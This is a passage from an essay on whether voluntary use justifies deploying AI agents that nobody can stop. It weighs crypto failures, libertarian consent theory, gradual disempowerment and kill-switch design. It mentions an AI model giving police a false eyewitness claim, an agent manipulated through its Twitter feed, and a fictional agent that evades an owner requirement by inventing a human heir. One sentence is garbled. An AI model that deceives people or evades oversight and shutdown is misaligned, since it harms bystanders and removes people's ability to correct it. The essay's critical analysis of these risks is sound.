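AI raises electricity demand in the same way. Tech Xplore (2026) reports a forecast by researchers at four universities that data centres and crypto mining together will raise American power costs by 6% to 29% on average by 2030, and by up to 57% in some areas. Ordinary company-run AI services would contribute to these costs, as would uncontrollable ones.

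### The crash of October 2025 and the Binance theft

Crypto traders often bet with borrowed money. Suppose a trader puts up $10,000 and borrows $90,000 from an exchange to buy $100,000 of bitcoin. If the price fell by 10%, the trader's $10,000 would be gone, so the exchange sells the bitcoin before then to recover its loan.

On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Chinese goods by 100%. Bitcoin fell about 10% within minutes, and each forced sale pushed prices down further and triggered more forced sales. White reports in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* that exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions funded with borrowed money.

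That total greatly overstates what the traders lost. The trader in the example would add $100,000 to it but lose only the original $10,000. But Independent Reserve's *$19b flash crash wipes markets as Trump threatens tariffs* repeats a claim that some exchanges report only one forced sale per second, however many happen, so the true total may be much higher.

Some traders lost positions even though they had bet correctly. When a losing trader's collateral and the exchange's insurance fund can't cover a loss, many exchanges close other people's winning bets, a practice called auto-deleveraging. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts about $2.05 billion of positions closed this way on Hyperliquid, a trading platform that runs on a blockchain. Anyone using such a bet to protect another investment would suddenly have lost that protection.

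*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains why such a platform needs this kind of rule. When traders hold their own coins, pursuing the losers for the money later often isn't feasible, so a program has to restore the balance at once. The rule was public, and traders had accepted it by using the platform. Binance, which has managers, could also make amends afterwards. It paid $283 million to customers who had lost positions because of faulty prices on its platform and set aside another $400 million for others.

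There is little sign that the crash hurt anyone outside the market. White, who is usually very critical of the industry, calls it "fairly contained". Wright, in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age*, makes a similar case from inside the industry, and a contributor to Finextra adds that smart contracts kept running and governments bailed nobody out. Galaxy's *State of Crypto Leverage Q4 2025* found few visible signs of stress at the managed lenders, and says they have largely stopped making the unsecured loans that caused their predecessors to fail. But Galaxy is a crypto company, and Garcia Ocampo and colleagues note that many large platforms don't publish financial statements, so some stress might have been hidden.

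On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest crypto exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance froze withdrawals, promised to repay everyone and reopened in stages. The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026) reports that the company soon replaced about 95% of the stolen coins from its treasury and from emergency and insurance funds. EconoTimes' *Binance Puts Breach Impact at $6.3 Billion, Including Frozen Assets* (2026) adds that roughly $3 billion of the total was frozen on blockchain networks, so the final loss may be much smaller.

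Customers withdrew little of their money. Net withdrawals after the reopening came to $3.6 billion in that early count and $4.72 billion in IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026). Even the larger figure is less than 3% of the $171 billion that Binance held for customers, whereas FTX lost 37%. Bitcoin was about 5% cheaper than before the theft. One professional investor quoted in the Straits Times said that anyone who wants to trade or hedge in crypto "will have to be on Binance", although he could avoid using it by giup trading crypto.

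By these measures, the largest cyber theft in history barely affected outsiders, but the measures don't cover how the thieves use the money. United Nations investigators have said for years that North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to pay for its weapons programmes. If the billions that nobody froze also pay for weapons, the people most at risk are residents of Seoul, most of whom have never had a Binance account.

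### How much this says about AI services

FTX and Celsius are weak evidence about uncontrollable services because people controlled both companies. Bankman-Fried could have left his customers' money alone, and Mashinsky could have stopped telling people that Celsius was safer than a bank. Both cases show what happens when people abuse their control, and a defender of self-sovereign agents might even count them as evidence for taking people out of the system.

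The automated lenders support that defence better than anything else in the record. But each does a few simple things, and its designers could plan in advance for a fall in the value of a borrower's collateral. An AI agent that chooses its own way of earning money can get into situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, since no single party can stop bitcoin. China banned mining in 2021, when it had most of the world's miners. According to Benetton and colleagues, the American share of mining then rose from about 8% to more than 30%. A government could remove the miners within its borders, but mining then raised electricity bills for people who lived near miners in other places. Plattsburgh's city council voted for an 18-month moratorium in 2018, and Benetton and colleagues warn that such bans would probably just move the problem elsewhere.

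The crypto failures of 2022 had small spillovers because ordinary banks had put little money into crypto, which kept it separate from the rest of finance. Nothing similar separates AI agents from the public. An agent that sends emails, writes articles or fills in forms on websites deals with outsiders from its first day, and it can bother them even without failing.

Token losses are a poor measure of harm. Part of the $40 billion that Terra's investors lost had existed only while people believed in the tokens, and some of the rest went to investors who sold early. Token losses are also unusually easy to count and repair. Binance could replace stolen bitcoins with equivalent ones, but nobody can replace Scott Shambaugh's reputation or the weeks a detective spent on a false tip generated by an AI model.

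## Capabilities that grow after people have opted in

Someone who pays an AI agent a dollar to translate a page has agreed to a translation. But the dollar also adds a little to the agent's funds, and in five years the agent may have used those funds to gain abilities far beyond translation. Even if no service changes, people can end up with something they never agreed to, because millions of them may each make a harmless choice and together produce a result that none of them wanted.

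These two problems need different remedies. A deployer can limit a single agent's growth by capping what it may own or do, but can't limit the combined effect of thousands of services that other people launched.

### What the original agreement covers

An agent can gain abilities after launch by buying better tools, switching to a better language model when one comes out, or rewriting its own code, as agents at the top of Qu and colleagues' four-level scale do.

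An AI service's influence can also grow while its software stays the same. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a system that can only talk. Once its user stops second-guessing it, the system is in effect making the decisions, and its answers affect how soon that happens. The harm an answer can do depends on how far the user trusts the system, which changes with use. A safety check at launch might therefore correctly find that no single answer can do much harm, but that finding may no longer hold later. The paper concludes that the dangerous capability is persistence rather than intelligence.

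Suppose a woman starts using the translation agent in January, and by December it also lends money and runs political advertising. On the most natural reading, she agreed only to buy translations. This hardly affects her own claims, because she pays by the page and can stop at any time, so each payment is a new agreement. The changes would undermine her consent only if she didn't know about them and would have stopped using the agent if she had known, as with the man in Feinberg's example who traded his horse for a barren cow.

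A user's consent to new capabilities is more doubtful if the agent manages something for her, such as her savings, because she doesn't decide each month whether to keep using it. Many companies treat continued use as acceptance of new terms. That is reasonable if the company tells customers what has changed and they can easily leave, but much less so if an agent rewrites itself every night and nobody, including its deployer, records the changes.

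Leaving also has a limited effect, because a customer can't take back what she has already paid and the agent can go on spending it. She isn't to blame for what it does next, just as someone who once bought shoes isn't to blame for what the shoemaker does with the profit. But the deployer can't count her as someone who chose the agent in its current form. If a million people used it in its first year and 50,000 still do, at most 50,000 have opted in to what it has become.

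Perhaps people could agree in advance to whatever the agent becomes, but common open-ended agreements seem acceptable largely because they leave people a way out or limit what they can lose. People marry without knowing what their spouse will be like in thirty years, but they can divorce. Shareholders accept that a company may change its business completely (Nokia began as a paper mill), but they can sell their shares and can't lose more than they paid for them. Without either protection, agreeing to whatever an agent becomes looks more like a contract to sell oneself into slavery, which Mill would void. If the user can lose only $50, it looks more like buying a lottery ticket, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with it.

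Even if users agreed in advance to a service gaining new capabilities, their agreement wouldn't cover people who don't use it. A stranger who puts up with junk email from a translation agent hasn't agreed to the agent becoming a lender with a political advertising business.

A libertarian might object that banning a launch because of what the agent could become is like locking up a man because he might commit a crime. Nozick opposes locking the man up if the crime depends on a decision he hasn't made yet. He is more open to restraining people whom we regard as "mechanisms now set into operation", who may do wrong without deciding anything further. Few people fit that description, but an agent that funds and rewrites itself fits it quite well. After the launch, its deployer may have no decision left to make, so there would be no point in waiting for one. Nozick's rule that people disadvantaged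 by a ban must be compensated would still apply.

### How fast an agent's money could grow

Suppose an agent starts with $10,000 and reinvests everything it earns. If it earns a return of *r* each month, then after *n* months it has

$10,000 × (1 + r)^n

| Monthly return | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $18,000 | $58,000 | $187,000 |
| 20% | $89,000 | $7.1 million | $560 million |

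An AI agent that ends up with $187,000 can rent a fair amount of computing, as a well-paid professional can, while one that ends up with $560 million could buy companies. The two agents would look the same on launch day, and their first customers would have agreed to the same thing.

The larger figure is very unlikely, because the agent would have to invest its last dollar as profitably as its first. In its final month it would have to make about $94 million. At ten cents a page, that would mean translating more than 900 million pages that month, and it would run out of customers long before then. Other agents would also copy any method that earned 20% a month, which would drive the return down. If the growth continued for ten years, the agent would have about $32 trillion, roughly the annual output of the American economy.

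Both rows of the table also assume that returns are steady. If the agent instead gains 45% in half of the months and loses 35% in the other half, its average monthly return is still 5%, but a gain and a loss together leave it with about 94% of what it had (1.45 × 0.65). After thirty of each, its $10,000 has shrunk to about $1,700.

An agent can also lose everything at once, for example to a hacker or a bug. If this has a 2% chance of happening each month, only about 30% of agents last five years. Qu and colleagues point out that small errors accumulate because agents build on their own earlier output, and that an agent's attempts to improve itself can break things that used to work.

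Finally, the developer may want the agent's earnings. Qu and colleagues describe agents that keep all their earnings, agents that share a wallet with the developer, and agents that hand over part of any surplus above a set amount. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. A developer who takes everything above $20,000 stops the compounding, perhaps without thinking about safety.

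Most agents will probably stay small or fail. This is a reason to worry less about any particular agent, but also a reason to cap how much an agent can hold, because a deployer who thinks the agent will never hold $50,000 gives up very little by making that the limit.

A cap on the money each agent starts with wouldn't limit the total that agents hold later. Suppose 10,000 people each launch an agent with $10,000, and each agent earns 5% a month but has a 2% chance every month of losing everything. After five years, about 3,000 agents remain, and together they hold more than $550 million.

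### A million quarters

The best-known defence of results that nobody planned is Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain example. Nozick asks readers to imagine that society has whatever distribution of wealth they think is just, perhaps equal shares, and calls it D1. Chamberlain, a star basketball player, then signs a contract with a team. At every home game, each fan puts 25 cents of the ticket price into a box with Chamberlain's name on it. A million people come during the season, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Nozick calls this new distribution D2 and asks whether it is unjust.

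Nozick thinks D2 is just. The fans were entitled to their money under D1, so they were entitled to give some of it to Chamberlain. People who don't care about basketball can't complain either, because "third parties still have their legitimate shares". If D2 is just even though it is unequal, then justice doesn't require equality or any other fixed pattern. He adds that no such pattern could last "without continuous interference with people's lives". To keep everyone equal, the government would have to stop fans from paying Chamberlain or regularly take the money back.

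The same reasoning would protect a deployer whose translation agent made 25 cents from each of a million customers. Each customer was free to spend the money, and people who never used the agent have as much as before.

In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (first published in 1977), Cohen denies that third parties keep what they had, because what you can do with your share depends partly on what other people have. Suppose ten villagers have $1,000 each, and then one of them acquires another $250,000. The other nine still have $1,000 each, but when the village hall comes up for sale, he can outbid them even if they pool their money, and then decide who may hold meetings there.

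Cohen includes unborn people among the third parties. The villagers' children will grow up in a place where one family owns the hall, and they never had the chance to keep their quarters. Cohen also doubts that the fans agreed to as much as Nozick supposes. Someone who gladly pays 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play may not want him to become powerful, and may never have thought about it. Sigal Samuel makes a similar point that using a chatbot isn't agreeing to the larger project of building AGI.

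The libertarian Robert Nozick would reply that an official with the power to keep everyone's wealth equal is also a danger. He argues that the rich have less reason to capture a minimal state, because it has few favours to hand out.

The libertarian Eric Mack, a critic of Cohen's work on Nozick, asks why we should expect the side effects of such wealth to be bad on balance. *Wilt Chamberlain Redux* (Rodgers and Rodgers 2017) discusses an answer from the philosopher Gordon Barnes. Barnes accepts that Chamberlain's earnings might hurt nobody, but says that many similar transactions over a long time could produce extreme inequality, which would hurt people. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Barnes complains that Mack offers no evidence.

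Rodgers and Rodgers reply that libertarian theories already deal with this. Nozick allows people to acquire property only if doing so doesn't make others worse off, and he seems to apply the same limit to later transfers. Mack's version forbids owners to use their property in ways that severely limit other people's ability to use their own talents, even if the owners never touch those people. If the man with $251,000 bought every workplace in the village and refused to hire the other nine, he would probably break Mack's rule.

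Under either rule, though, someone has to look at what the payments add up to, and not only at whether each customer paid willingly.

Nozick himself says it is unrealistic to hope that people will preserve a pattern voluntarily, because they would need to know which of their actions upset it and coordinate with distant strangers. That seems right, and it applies to customers too. But if customers can't foresee what their payments will add up to, the payments aren't evidence that they wanted the result.

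### Harms too small to notice

A customer might reply that a single dollar makes no difference. Derek Parfit discusses this kind of excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and each turn increases the victim's pain too slightly for the victim to notice, but by the end the pain is severe.

Then each torturer instead presses a button once, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but now no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks they still act wrongly. Even if an act harms nobody by itself, it may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

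The philosopher Shelly Kagan doubts that there are harms like this. If a victim feels fine at the start and terrible at the end, some turn of the switch must make a difference that the victim would report. Nobody knows which turn it will be, so each person who turns the switch has a small chance of causing noticeable harm. Kagan and Parfit would therefore agree that the torturers do wrong, but for different reasons.

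This doesn't mean that everyone who buys a translation does wrong. Parfit's principle applies to people who know, or should know, what they are contributing to. The torturers know what their buttons do together, but a customer with a page to translate usually doesn't know what the purchase contributes to and can't be expected to. The deployer has much less of an excuse, because it can see the total number of users and what the agent is doing with their money.

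The torturers also use force, so a libertarian can condemn them without accepting any conclusion about markets. But Parfit's example refutes the simple argument that choices can't do harm together if no single one harms anyone.

### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found evidence that willing users of a service can make one another worse off. In an experiment with real money at stake, they asked more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), also describes the experiment.

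Students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an app for four weeks while everyone else on campus kept using it. The researchers told students that a price would later be drawn at random and offered only to those who had said they would accept that much. This gave students a reason to be honest, because someone who would leave for $40 but asked for $100 might miss an offer of $60.

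The researchers then asked how much students would want if the other participants at their university were also being asked to leave. Finally, they asked how students would value having all the participants leave, themselves included.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment the average user wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment the average user wanted when others were also being asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
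| What the average user would *pay* for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| What the average participant would pay, counting non-users | $43 | $9 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to give up the app, but would have paid $24 for the whole campus to be without it. Among people who didn't use TikTok, 83% would have paid to get rid of it.

These answers are consistent because they compare different things. The $55 is the difference between using TikTok and being the one person who doesn't:

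value of using it = (using it while others do) − (not using it while others do)

To find out whether TikTok benefits a user, we have to compare using it with a campus where nobody does:

benefit from its existence = (using it while others do) − (nobody using it)

If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, using TikTok on a campus that has it is worth −$24. Quitting while everyone else stays would cost that user another $55, so being the only one without the app is worth about −$79. The user therefore keeps the app but would prefer that nobody had it. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from separate questions, but it shows how a service can become popular by making life worse for people who don't use it.

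Mill treated a person's voluntary choice as evidence that the chosen thing is desirable, or at least endurable, to that person. The experiment suggests that for some products, the choice shows only that using the product is better than being left out. Among students who used an app they wished didn't exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for using it, and the main reason for 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok.

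The evidence is weaker for Instagram than for TikTok. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having it on campus, so the average of −$6 doesn't mean that most of them would have paid to remove it. The survey answers also don't fully match the payments. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Four weeks without an app on one campus is also different from a world in which nobody invented it. College students may care more than older people about missing out. Some of the researchers founded a company that arranges group breaks from social media.

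Still, the method doesn't make every popular product look bad. Only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without Maps, the navigation app the researchers used for comparison. A translation agent is probably more like Maps, since you don't miss out on anything when your neighbour uses one. An AI service that schedules evenings for a group of friends, or screens job applicants, could be more like TikTok.

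Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies can profit from making things worse for people who don't use their product. TikTok, for example, doesn't let people without an account read comments. An agent that adjusts its behaviour to whatever is profitable might discover the same tactic, even if its deployer never thought of it.

### Gradual disempowerment

The combined effects of people's decisions to use AI may be harder to see than TikTok's effects on a campus are for its students. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that many separate decisions to use AI could eventually leave humanity without influence over its own future, even if no AI system ever tries to take power.

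Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies and governments serve people at all. Part of the reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems *need* people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has reason to educate them and avoid making them too angry. Businesses need workers, who spend their wages on what businesses make. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy.

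If AI systems can do nearly all of this work more cheaply, governments and businesses will need people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries funded by oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxing citizens and so can give them less say.

One part of society might not be able to correct problems in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. If the government supports people who have lost their wages, those people come to depend on it, and the government has less reason to listen to them. People might become richer but lose any say in how society changes. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford food.

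Firms and customers can adopt AI without anyone forcing them to. A firm replaces its accountants with AI because its competitors already have, and customers choose the firm because it is cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues expect staying out to become a greater disadvantage as AI mediates more of culture. People may eventually have no practical way to opt out of some parts of that culture, much as they already need lawyers to deal with the courts.

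*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before people compete with fully autonomous agents, they will probably compete with other people who work with AI. If these teams of people and AI do more work for less money, they could win even if their work reflects human values less well.

How serious this would be depends on whether people could reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence *and* have no realistic way to get it back. Relying on a technology doesn't by itself meet that definition, since almost everyone relies on the electricity grid, but voters can still change who regulates it.

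The most detailed objections come from a set of rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if wages disappear, income will still go to people, because people will own the capital. Those owners can have AI systems invest for them, and governments can tax whatever the AI systems earn. This could leave a small group with enormous power, but it wouldn't disempower everybody. It is also hard to see why the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies would compete until they lost control themselves, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. The notes include a guess that humanity as a whole is about ten times less likely to lose power with AI systems that do what people want than to face an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI systems that don't.

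Another argument in the notes is that handing over decisions may not be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent and a trustworthy AI might govern better. If the process is gradual, people will also have time to notice it and respond.

One reply is that owning something isn't the same as controlling it. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. Shareholders are a better example, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which people noticed. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author admits to having very little sense of what their own stocks are doing. A sceptic answers that companies mostly serve their shareholders anyway, and asks for a simple story in which each step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems instead of rich people. The request is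 fair, and the paper doesn't really meet it.

Another commenter in the same discussion doubts that obedient AI would solve the problem. People who would rather not question their beliefs may get assistants that don't push them to, and an assistant that only follows its user's preferences won't make the user any wiser.

*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up, argues that even very clever readers avoid the argument. They accept that people may lose economic importance, but then discuss details of the economic model and don't consider what would happen to the state. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that the argument is sound, because readers can avoid unsound arguments too.

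Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which the loss of influence feeds on itself but leave out the ways people might resist it. Societies think about what is happening to them, and people form movements and fight back. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the technology is advanced enough to cause the loss of influence that people fear. On this view the future could still go badly, but a slow loss of influence that nobody opposes is unlikely.

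This seems a good reason to doubt that humanity will drift quietly into powerlessness. But the sceptics' own forecast is still a problem for anyone who thinks voluntary use justifies deployment. If a small group ends up owning nearly everything because billions of people made sensible purchases, most of those people will have lost influence without agreeing to it. Cohen worried about this outcome, and his argument applies whether the new owner is a person or a machine.

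### How to tell whether refusing has become costly

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of the economy that goes to AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major business decisions they make. These figures would show whether people are losing influence, but not whether anyone can still opt out. For example, a company's customers could remain free to shop elsewhere even if an AI made most of the company's decisions.

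The most direct test would be to repeat the TikTok experiment with AI services. Researchers could ask people how much money they would need to give up an AI assistant for a month on their own, and how much they would need, or would pay, to have everyone in their workplace or town give it up too. If people would need a large payment to quit alone but would pay for everyone to quit, the service has trapped them. If they would also need a large payment to accept everyone quitting, it is probably doing them good. Repeating the test each year would show whether the trap was getting worse.

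We could also check whether people who refuse to use AI earn less after others adopt it. Suppose a translator who refuses earns $4,000 a month. If her colleagues start using AI and their pay rises to $6,000 while hers stays the same, she has missed a benefit but lost nothing. If her pay falls to $2,500 because clients now expect faster work, as in Meng's arms race, refusing has become expensive. If she then started using AI, that would be little evidence that she was glad it existed.

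Researchers could also check how many banks, clinics and employers still let people deal with a human instead of an AI, and how much more time or money that takes. A bank that keeps a telephone line for people who don't want to talk to an AI offers a real choice if someone answers in five minutes. If the wait is three hours, most customers will choose the AI, and the bank can still describe their choice as voluntary.

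## What changes when nobody can stop the service

A bank that keeps customers waiting three hours to speak to a human can hire more staff, and a regulator can order it to. If nobody controls a service, nobody can act on a complaint about it. Some developers still give up control on purpose, for reasons that a critic should take seriously.

### Why anyone would throw away the off switch

An operator can make a promise believable by giving up the power to break it. Suppose an AI bookkeeping service is worth $100 a year to a small firm, charges $20, and takes $40 of staff time to set up. The firm would be $40 better off in the first year. But once the firm has moved its records, an operator who controls the fee could raise it to $99, leaving the firm $39 worse off that year. An owner who foresaw this would not sign up, and the operator would earn nothing. If the fee is part of a program that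 nobody can alter, the owner can sign up without that risk, so the firm gains $40 and the operator earns $20.

Strangers can also trade more easily. Marino and Juels explain that a smart contract can effectively guarantee payment once the seller has delivered, so the buyer and seller don't need to trust each other or fall under the same court. This also helps criminals, who tend not to trust one another and could never take their deals to court. An automatic payout might persuade a stranger to carry out a cyberattack or a murder for a bounty.

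A service that nobody can stop is also hard to censor. In December 2010, without a court order, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which was publishing American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks began accepting bitcoin the following year. A translation agent that didn't depend on any such company could keep working for a newspaper that its government wanted to silence, but also for fraudsters.

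Finally, users may need protection from the operator. FTX's customers lost their money because Bankman-Fried could spend it. Honest operators can also upset users by withdrawing something they rely on. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

Most of these benefits don't require a service that nobody can stop. The small firm needs a fixed fee, and FTX's customers needed their deposits to be out of Bankman-Fried's reach. A service could offer either and still have an off switch, as long as closing it returned everyone's money. An operator who held the switch could threaten to close the service unless customers paid more, but it could be held instead by someone with nothing to gain from the threat. This arrangement protects less well against censorship, because a government can pressure anyone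 who is able to close the service. Censorship resistance is therefore the best argument for having no off switch.

### What builders hope to gain

Hu and colleagues asked people who build self-sovereign agents why they want them. They interviewed 13 people, mostly developers and founders, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also analysed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum conference.

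The main motive was trust. One developer said "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". Another said people trust an agent that holds its own keys because no founder can suddenly sell off its tokens. A third thought anyone who deposits money with an agent needs cryptographic proof that nobody has hijacked it. Some interviewees also distrusted any system that a single company could alter, and one liked the idea of an agent that keeps carrying out a policy after the people who wrote it have moved on.

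The claim that AIs don't trick people is the weakest of these reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 told the Philadelphia police that it remembered seeing someone near a murder scene. Sealing an agent's keys in hardware also doesn't stop outsiders from fooling it. One developer recalled that in the Spore.fun experiment, adversaries filled an agent's Twitter feed with posts about a token until the agent believed it owned the token. Another interviewee ran an app where agents published posts that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete.

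Hu and colleagues found that builders had not fully anticipated many of these problems. A company can learn from such problems and update its product, but the builder of a sealed agent has to get the design right before launch.

The study is good evidence of what some builders want, but it doesn't show that other people would trust these agents. The researchers found their interviewees by emailing known developers and asking for referrals, and they didn't interview bystanders.

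### Who holds the kill switch

A kill switch lets someone shut an agent down immediately. Hu and colleagues argue that including one "defeats the purpose of trustlessness". Investors have to trust the founder again if the founder can stop the agent, but they have to trust a language model that makes mistakes if nobody can.

In a recorded talk, Tomasz Stanczak, who founded the Ethereum software company Nethermind, said that the code of an ordinary smart contract is strict and makes almost no mistakes, while an agent "hallucinates and makes surprising decisions". This is a reason to treat the two differently, since locking a short lending program that experts have checked line by line is much safer than locking an agent whose behaviour nobody can check in this way.

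But builders don't have to choose between trusting one founder completely and trusting nobody. Interviewees suggested human "counselors" who could veto unusual actions, and a group whose members would have to approve an upgrade together or could freeze the agent. Suppose five people hold keys to a kill switch, and any three of them can use it. If each has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least three do is

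10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

With a single keyholder, the chance of corruption would be 10%. The same calculation applies to emergencies. If each keyholder is unreachable 10% of the time, the chance that too few will answer is only 0.9%.

The real risk would be higher if the five keyholders were old friends who all owned the agent's token, because whatever tempted one would probably tempt the others. If the switch only pauses the agent and returns people's deposits, corrupt keyholders can interrupt the service but can't steal anything. A government could still put pressure on three of them, although this would be difficult if the five lived in different countries.

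### Leaving a service and ending it

The consent argument is most convincing when users can leave, someone can correct mistakes, and people who suffer losses can recover them. All three conditions are harder to meet when nobody can control the service. A user may not be able to leave if a program has locked up her money and nobody can change its rules. A deployer who discovers that an agent is defrauding strangers can't stop it, so premise 3, that the service infringes no third party's rights, stays false. The victims may also have nobody to sue.

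Many uncontrollable services, including the translation agent, would let their customers leave, but this protects only the customers. If all the agent's customers found out about the fraud and left, it could keep running on its savings or on fees from swindlers, and the 300 outsiders would keep receiving its emails. Somebody would have to end the service or change it to protect them.

Hu and Fangting say an agent that has lost its owner is like a feral animal. A dog's owner is responsible for what it does, but nobody is responsible for a feral cat. They expect that if nobody can shut such an agent down, people will contain it from outside. For example, websites could stop listing it, and stablecoin issuers could freeze its money.

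In one scenario, a technical standard dated 2035 requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. An agent could get around this by hiring people to pass the identity checks for it and inventing a human heir, so that it inherits itself. Stricter checks would also make fake identities more valuable. The scenario is fiction, but it suggests that a rule requiring a human owner would be hard to enforce unless someone could meet the owner in person.

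### Agreements that nobody can take back

Perhaps people who use an unstoppable service have agreed to give up the protection of an off switch. They can do this only if irrevocable agreements bind the people who make them.

Mill would void contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery, because he thinks freedom can't require that a person "should be free not to be free". Nozick, by contrast, believes a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery, and would also let him commit himself permanently never to do so.

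Rothbard, a libertarian like Nozick, disagrees with him, arguing in *The Ethics of Liberty* that people can transfer their property but not their will, so a person who has promised to be a slave may change his mind. On this view, someone who has transferred $500 to a smart contract can't demand it back just because she regrets it, but she could take back a promise to obey an agent for life. Mill draws a similar distinction by making an exception for agreements about money. If a user understood that she couldn't withdraw her $500 for ten years, Mill, Nozick and Rothbard could all accept that she had bound herself.

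None of this binds outsiders, because people can waive only their own claims. Nozick would let people sell themselves into slavery, but he soon adds that "some things individuals may choose for themselves, no one may choose for another". So a deployer can give up his own power to intervene, but he can't accept the results on a stranger's behalf.

Mill also thinks that an agreement can create duties to people who weren't part of it. His example is marriage, where a couple who want to separate still have obligations to their children. Similarly, a deployer who puts strangers at risk owes them some care. Giving up control doesn't cancel that duty, just as making yourself unable to keep a promise doesn't release you from it.

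A firm commitment can still leave a way out. Parfit imagines a young Russian who will inherit a large estate and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears losing his ideals as he ages, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. Only his wife can revoke it, and he asks her never to do so, even if he begs. Parfit asks whether she should keep her promise when he later changes his mind. The arrangement itself is useful to a deployer because it prevents the man from keeping the land out of greed but lets his wife stop the gift if, for example, a flood makes the land dangerous to live on.

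### The DAO and the agreement in the code

The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, tested an agreement of this kind in 2016. It raised ether worth about $150 million, and its investors voted on which projects to fund. Anyone who disagreed with the majority could split off and take their share of the money. Under the fund's published terms, the code was the agreement, and no other description could add to it or change it.

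On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited a mistake in the part of the code that let investors leave:

1. The attacker's program asked for its share of the fund.
2. The DAO sent the ether, which triggered the attacker's program again.
3. The program asked for its share a second time, before The DAO had recorded the first payment.
4. This repeated until about 3.6 million ether had gone, nearly a third of the fund.

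The next day, an open letter signed "The Attacker" appeared online. The writer said they had "rightfully claimed" the ether by using a feature of the code, and threatened legal action against anyone who tried to take it back. Nobody established whether the real attacker wrote the letter.

The letter was right that the terms made the code the agreement. But the investors thought each of them could withdraw one share, and they would not have invested if they had known a stranger could withdraw the same share over and over. By Feinberg's standard, that mistake makes their consent defective. The attacker's argument also works against the attacker, because if only the code binds anyone, nothing prevented the people who ran Ethereum's computers from installing different software.

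They had about four weeks to consider this, because The DAO's rules stopped the attacker from moving the ether until then. Supporters of a reversal thought it was absurd to let a thief keep the money when the whole network could see where it was. Opponents replied that people couldn't rely on a ledger that a majority could rewrite, and that a government might be next to ask for a change. An informal vote, weighted by how much ether people held, was about 87% in favour of a reversal, but the voters held only about 5% of all ether.

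On 20 July, most of the network switched to software that moved the ether to a new contract, where investors could collect it. A minority continued the original ledger, now known as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same amount on both ledgers, so people who opposed the change could continue under the old rules, an option that people who lose an ordinary vote rarely have.

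Marino and Juels count this kind of reversal as an exception to the rule that nobody can undo a transaction on a blockchain. The reversal depended on unusual luck, since the stolen ether couldn't move and the loss was large enough to get everyone's attention. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed a shared program that hundreds of Ethereum wallets depended on, which froze more than 500,000 ether. The owners asked for a similar rescue, but the community never agreed to one. The whole network would be very unlikely to split to help the 300 people who receive the translation agent's emails.

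### Tornado Cash and property that nobody owns

Ethereum's ledger is public, so anyone who knows which address is yours can see what you receive and spend. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides this trail. You deposit a standard amount, such as one ether, into a pool with other people's money and keep a secret code. Later, you use the code to withdraw one ether to a new address, and observers can't tell which deposit it came from. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has said he used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine. North Korean hackers have used it to launder stolen money. In 2020, the developers gave up their power to change the contracts that run the main pools.

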